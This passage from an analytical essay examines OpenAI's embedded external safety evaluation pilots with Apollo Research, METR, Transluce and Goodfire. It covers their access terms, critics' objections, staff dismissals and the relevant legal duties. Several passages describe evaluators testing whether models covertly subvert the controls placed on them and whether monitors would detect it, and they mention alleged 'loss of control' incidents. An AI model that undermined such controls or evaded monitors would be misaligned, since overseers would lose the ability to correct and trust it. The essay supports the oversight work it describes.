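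| Evaluator | Task | What OpenAI opens | What the evaluator may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant code and data, test results, monitoring records | Two reports, with redactions |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including any that existing tests missed | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, with redactions |
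| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents | A report on released models only, with redactions |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs by analysing models' internals | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Findings as the work proceeds |

**Apollo Research.** Six Apollo researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will test four claims: that training didn't reward *subversion* (a model's attempts to undermine the controls on itself or its successors), that demanding tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that the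 team can see reasoning and rewards from training runs and send its own prompts to intermediate checkpoints. The access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

Apollo can talk only to employees OpenAI has approved, though it may suggest names. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, quotes a further rule that Apollo can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitor was switched off for two weeks. Apollo can report this if the logs show the gap. If they don't, and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

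**METR** sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments within the chosen training run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this scope is narrower than METR's October proposal for a broad survey of how OpenAI's models misbehave. The two have agreed in principle on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but haven't settled its scope.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest terms for evaluators. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, get six weeks of access starting in early December. They can read raw chains of thought, study at least one model that only OpenAI's employees use, and run some of their own tests. They can ask for more access, and will report publicly what they asked for and whether they got it. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and desks.

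Transluce has editorial control over its report but can't publish results on internal-only models. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes that OpenAI's staff and executives can't settle. The committee can act on a warning about an internal model, but the public won't know about the warning. OpenAI and Transluce plan about eight weeks of broader access in early 2027.

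**Goodfire.** OpenAI says Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to make models safer. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it's hard to treat a company as a disinterested auditor when its client recently considered buying it. Goodfire may well help OpenAI find faults, though its findings would carry less weight as evidence for outsiders.

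### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Critics object to limits on the four evaluators in OpenAI's new safety program. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes are very narrow, that only two of the evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, where staff discuss their work (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). Mowshowitz says that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Mother Jones objects that the company has the final say on much of what the evaluators investigate.

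OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the company is giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking its main safety claims. OpenAI also told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

The critics are right about the wording of the promise. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI could answer that no employee sees everything either, because employees get only the access their work requires. METR deals with this in its October proposal by asking for the access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions would normally have, including training code and the company's simulation tools. An employee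 investigating a training run could presumably also ask a colleague about it without getting permission first.

The limit on conversations may matter more than the limit on files, because an evaluator needs to know which files to ask for. Suppose 1,000 people work on or near a training run, five of them know about a serious fault, and OpenAI approves 20 for interview without knowing which people know about it. The chance that the 20 include at least one of the five is about 10%. A manager who knows about the fault and wants to hide it could reduce that chance to zero. One of the five could still approach Apollo, but if that person isn't on the list, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which may discourage an employee who is worried about managers.

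Unrestricted access has risks too. According to CNA, AI companies worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. OpenAI's protocols include cool-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest, which address that risk more directly than keeping evaluators away from staff.

The new terms are better for readers than the summer's in one respect, because they let Apollo and Transluce explain how redactions affected their conclusions. METR and Redwood couldn't do this after their monitoring test. Readers who learn that OpenAI removed the evidence for a claim know to trust that claim less.

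On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Its research head, Alex Meinke, said the company understood the job to be limited to "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result. EconoTimes is a minor outlet and gives few details, so its account needs confirmation. If it is accurate, the narrower access would undermine the third of Apollo's four claims in particular, because evidence from one part of training can't show what models did later, when employees were using them.

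These pilots give access to more of the internals than the lowest assurance level in *Frontier AI Auditing* requires, but they don't cover the company's decisions, incidents and departments, as the second level would. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes *Frontier AI Auditing* as the founding framework of AVERI, Miles Brundage's auditing organisation.

### Three dismissals

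In October, between the promise and the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. All three had been closely involved with METR's report on Hugging Face. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators.

OpenAI's stated ground, as Mowshowitz relays it, was that the three had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. The three say the company was retreating from Altman's promise. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, says that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and scope, and that he asked colleagues why these conversations were happening when Altman had already committed to employee-like access. Korbak wrote after the November announcement that the promise was "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

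Both accounts could be true. A company can have a real rule against sharing certain information, and employees can break it in good faith because they think a public promise covers them, even while the company is backing away from that promise. To judge, outsiders would need to know what information the employees shared and what permission they had.

The three former employees have an obvious reason to think badly of OpenAI, but the November terms, which OpenAI wrote, support their main complaint about access. Even if OpenAI was entitled to fire them, the dismissals may also make other staff more cautious. Someone asked to help an evaluator may answer only the exact question, knowing that three colleagues lost their jobs over an outside collaboration.

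### Promises and legal duties

Altman's promise has no legal force, and neither does the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump on 29 September. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but points out that the company's announcement mentions the accord but not Altman's much stronger pledge.

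Some legal duties already apply, though they require less. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but a developer can comply by stating that it used none. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is stricter. Companies that sign it commit to having qualified independent evaluators test any model that poses systemic risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. Signing is optional, and a company could argue that terms like OpenAI's from November provide the "appropriate" access the code requires.

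A general duty to undergo audits comes later. Illinois' SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028.

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, calls for mandatory national safety rules and announces the company's support for four California bills. Two of the bills concern outside checks on AI companies. SB 813 deals with the infrastructure for independent safety assessments, and AB 1405 deals with standards for AI auditors. Common standards would weaken OpenAI's argument that embedded evaluation has no norms to follow. They would also make it harder for a company to offer four evaluators four different sets of terms.

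For now, the strongest legal pressure comes after something has gone wrong. In the week of the November announcement, California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro, Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". The state still has to prove these allegations. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents it would never show an invited evaluator, but usually too late to help the people who relied on the model.

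### Staff and money

Apollo's six people over four months amount to 24 person-months, far more than the three investigators had for Hugging Face. That is still not much time to follow models through training, testing and internal use at a company that changes them constantly. The incidents alone could occupy a larger team. If each of the 80 in Bonta's complaint took 18 person-days on site, as Hugging Face did, the total would be 1,440 person-days, or about six and a half years of work for one person. Most were probably simpler than the Hugging Face incident, but 18 person-days wasn't enough for that investigation.

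Even a well-staffed evaluator can't test safeguards that the company finishes too late. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, which has government funding and a lot of technical expertise, couldn't properly test the final safeguards on an earlier OpenAI model. The public had only OpenAI's word that it had fixed the problem and that its own testing confirmed the final version blocked every verified serious method of getting hacking help from the model.

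An evaluator that refuses payment, as Transluce does, avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but somebody else has to fund its work. It still isn't fully independent. Transluce will use OpenAI's computers in OpenAI's offices, and the broader assessment planned for 2027 depends on an agreement whose details the two haven't finalised, so Transluce could lose that access if it writes a harsh report.
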